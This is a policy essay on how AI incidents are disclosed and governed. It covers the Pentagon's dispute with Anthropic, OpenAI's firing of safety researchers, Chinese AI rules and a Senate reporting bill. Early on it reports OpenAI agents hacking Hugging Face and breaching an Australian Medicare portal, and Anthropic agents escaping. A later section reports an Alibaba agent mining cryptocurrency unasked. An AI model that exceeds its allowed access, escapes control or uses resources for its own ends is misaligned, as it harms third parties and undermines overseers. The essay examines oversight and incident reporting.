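In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Anthropic also disclosed that its own agents had escaped.

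Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of some of them months later. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government wasn't told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Because of the delay, the officials responsible for the portal didn't know for about three months that there was anything to check. The prime minister described the breach's direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

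The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about its own AI. A draft Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses in autonomous weapons, which suggests that senators consider its current records inadequate. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon has also made no statement about the AI demonstrations it failed to deliver in July.

Secrecy could hide many of a state's incidents, so counting known incidents would be a poor way to compare a state with a company. Much of what outsiders know about how the Pentagon handles AI suppliers comes from the Anthropic lawsuit, which forced the Pentagon to produce emails and internal memos.

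### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, despite the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

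Anthropic gave partly technical reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

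The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic had no objection. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war.

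On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label mainly with foreign sabotage in mind. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

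Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could enforce its limits only through the contract. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

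Supporters of the Pentagon think she missed the main point. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face real uncertainty if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington took a similar view of the second designation, holding by two votes to one that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

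Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An article on the legal site Lawfare predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

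There is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and even Kane and Chaudhry see problems with leaving those decisions to a supplier. The Pentagon also had a sound reason to use several suppliers. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, and that about 90% of the classified work had moved elsewhere (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

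NSPM-11 then extended the pressure to other companies. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The public text doesn't mention usage limits, but Kane and Chaudhry see it as a response to Anthropic and think it will favour suppliers that impose the fewest limits. In a hybrid programme, a company's refusal is one of the few safety checks that don't depend on the state. Suppliers who saw what happened to Anthropic may be more reluctant to tell the Pentagon that a model isn't ready.

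### OpenAI's dismissed researchers

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a very different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term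 interests.

Chan reports no further detail from OpenAI about what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has a right to protect its secrets, and some information about an escaped agent would be dangerous to publish. But even a justified dismissal could make the remaining staff more guarded with outside evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and the other groups show that it didn't stop outside evaluation, but not whether its staff feel free to speak.

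The researchers could publish their side, which staff of a classified programme would find much harder. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, in its case against the Pentagon. But Anthropic could challenge its punishment as a free speech violation because the government had imposed it. The First Amendment doesn't restrict a private employer such as OpenAI, so its former staff would need a different legal claim.

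### China's control over its companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but the state can give them instructions that an American company would probably fight in court. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told the largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The order probably made it harder for the companies to expand their computing power in the short term, but it helped Chinese chip makers.

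The state can therefore make its companies accept slower progress when it cares enough about another goal. In these two cases the goals appear to have been secrecy and self-reliance. But its general policy favours rapid adoption. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Like the Pentagon's 30-day rule, this target covers how quickly people adopt AI, not how well it works.

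China also sets safety duties that American federal law doesn't. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with the model giving acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Many of the risks the guidance lists are political, such as content that threatens state power or national unity, and passing the tests doesn't rule out a model escaping from a data centre.

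The 2023 rules also don't cover models that a developer hasn't offered to the public in mainland China. A company could train a dangerous model and use it in-house without being subject to them, much as research before release can fall outside the EU's AI Act. In September 2025 a government-backed framework warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, but its recommendations are voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls in very general terms for better monitoring of AI risks.

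Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These rules would probably apply if an escaped agent did enough damage. They don't guarantee that the public finds out, but some Chinese developers publish failures. Around the end of 2025, researchers at Alibaba described an agent that had used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had asked it to. Too little is public about Chinese companies and the Chinese military to say whether such failures are more or less common there than in the United States.

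### The Senate's reporting bill

In October 2026, US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed that companies with military AI contracts worth $100 million or more report to the Pentagon on the safety of their models. The companies would have to disclose, among other things, who has access to model weights and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or taken actions nobody prompted (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

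| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers to the state | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Proposed Senate bill | Large military AI contractors to the Pentagon | 72 hours for a national security incident such as stolen weights; 7 days for worrying model behaviour |
| China's cyber incident rules | Network operators to the authorities | 4 hours for a serious incident, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

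The seven days would start when a company discovered that the behaviour was material, so a company that was slow to investigate could still report late. A rule like this would also have done little to help Australia in the Medicare case, because the company would have reported to the Pentagon.

Still, the bill would use the government's buying power to get information that no federal law now requires, and Congress would not have to agree on general AI regulation first. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The reports could help the Pentagon notice patterns across suppliers that no single company could see, if it had enough experts to read them.
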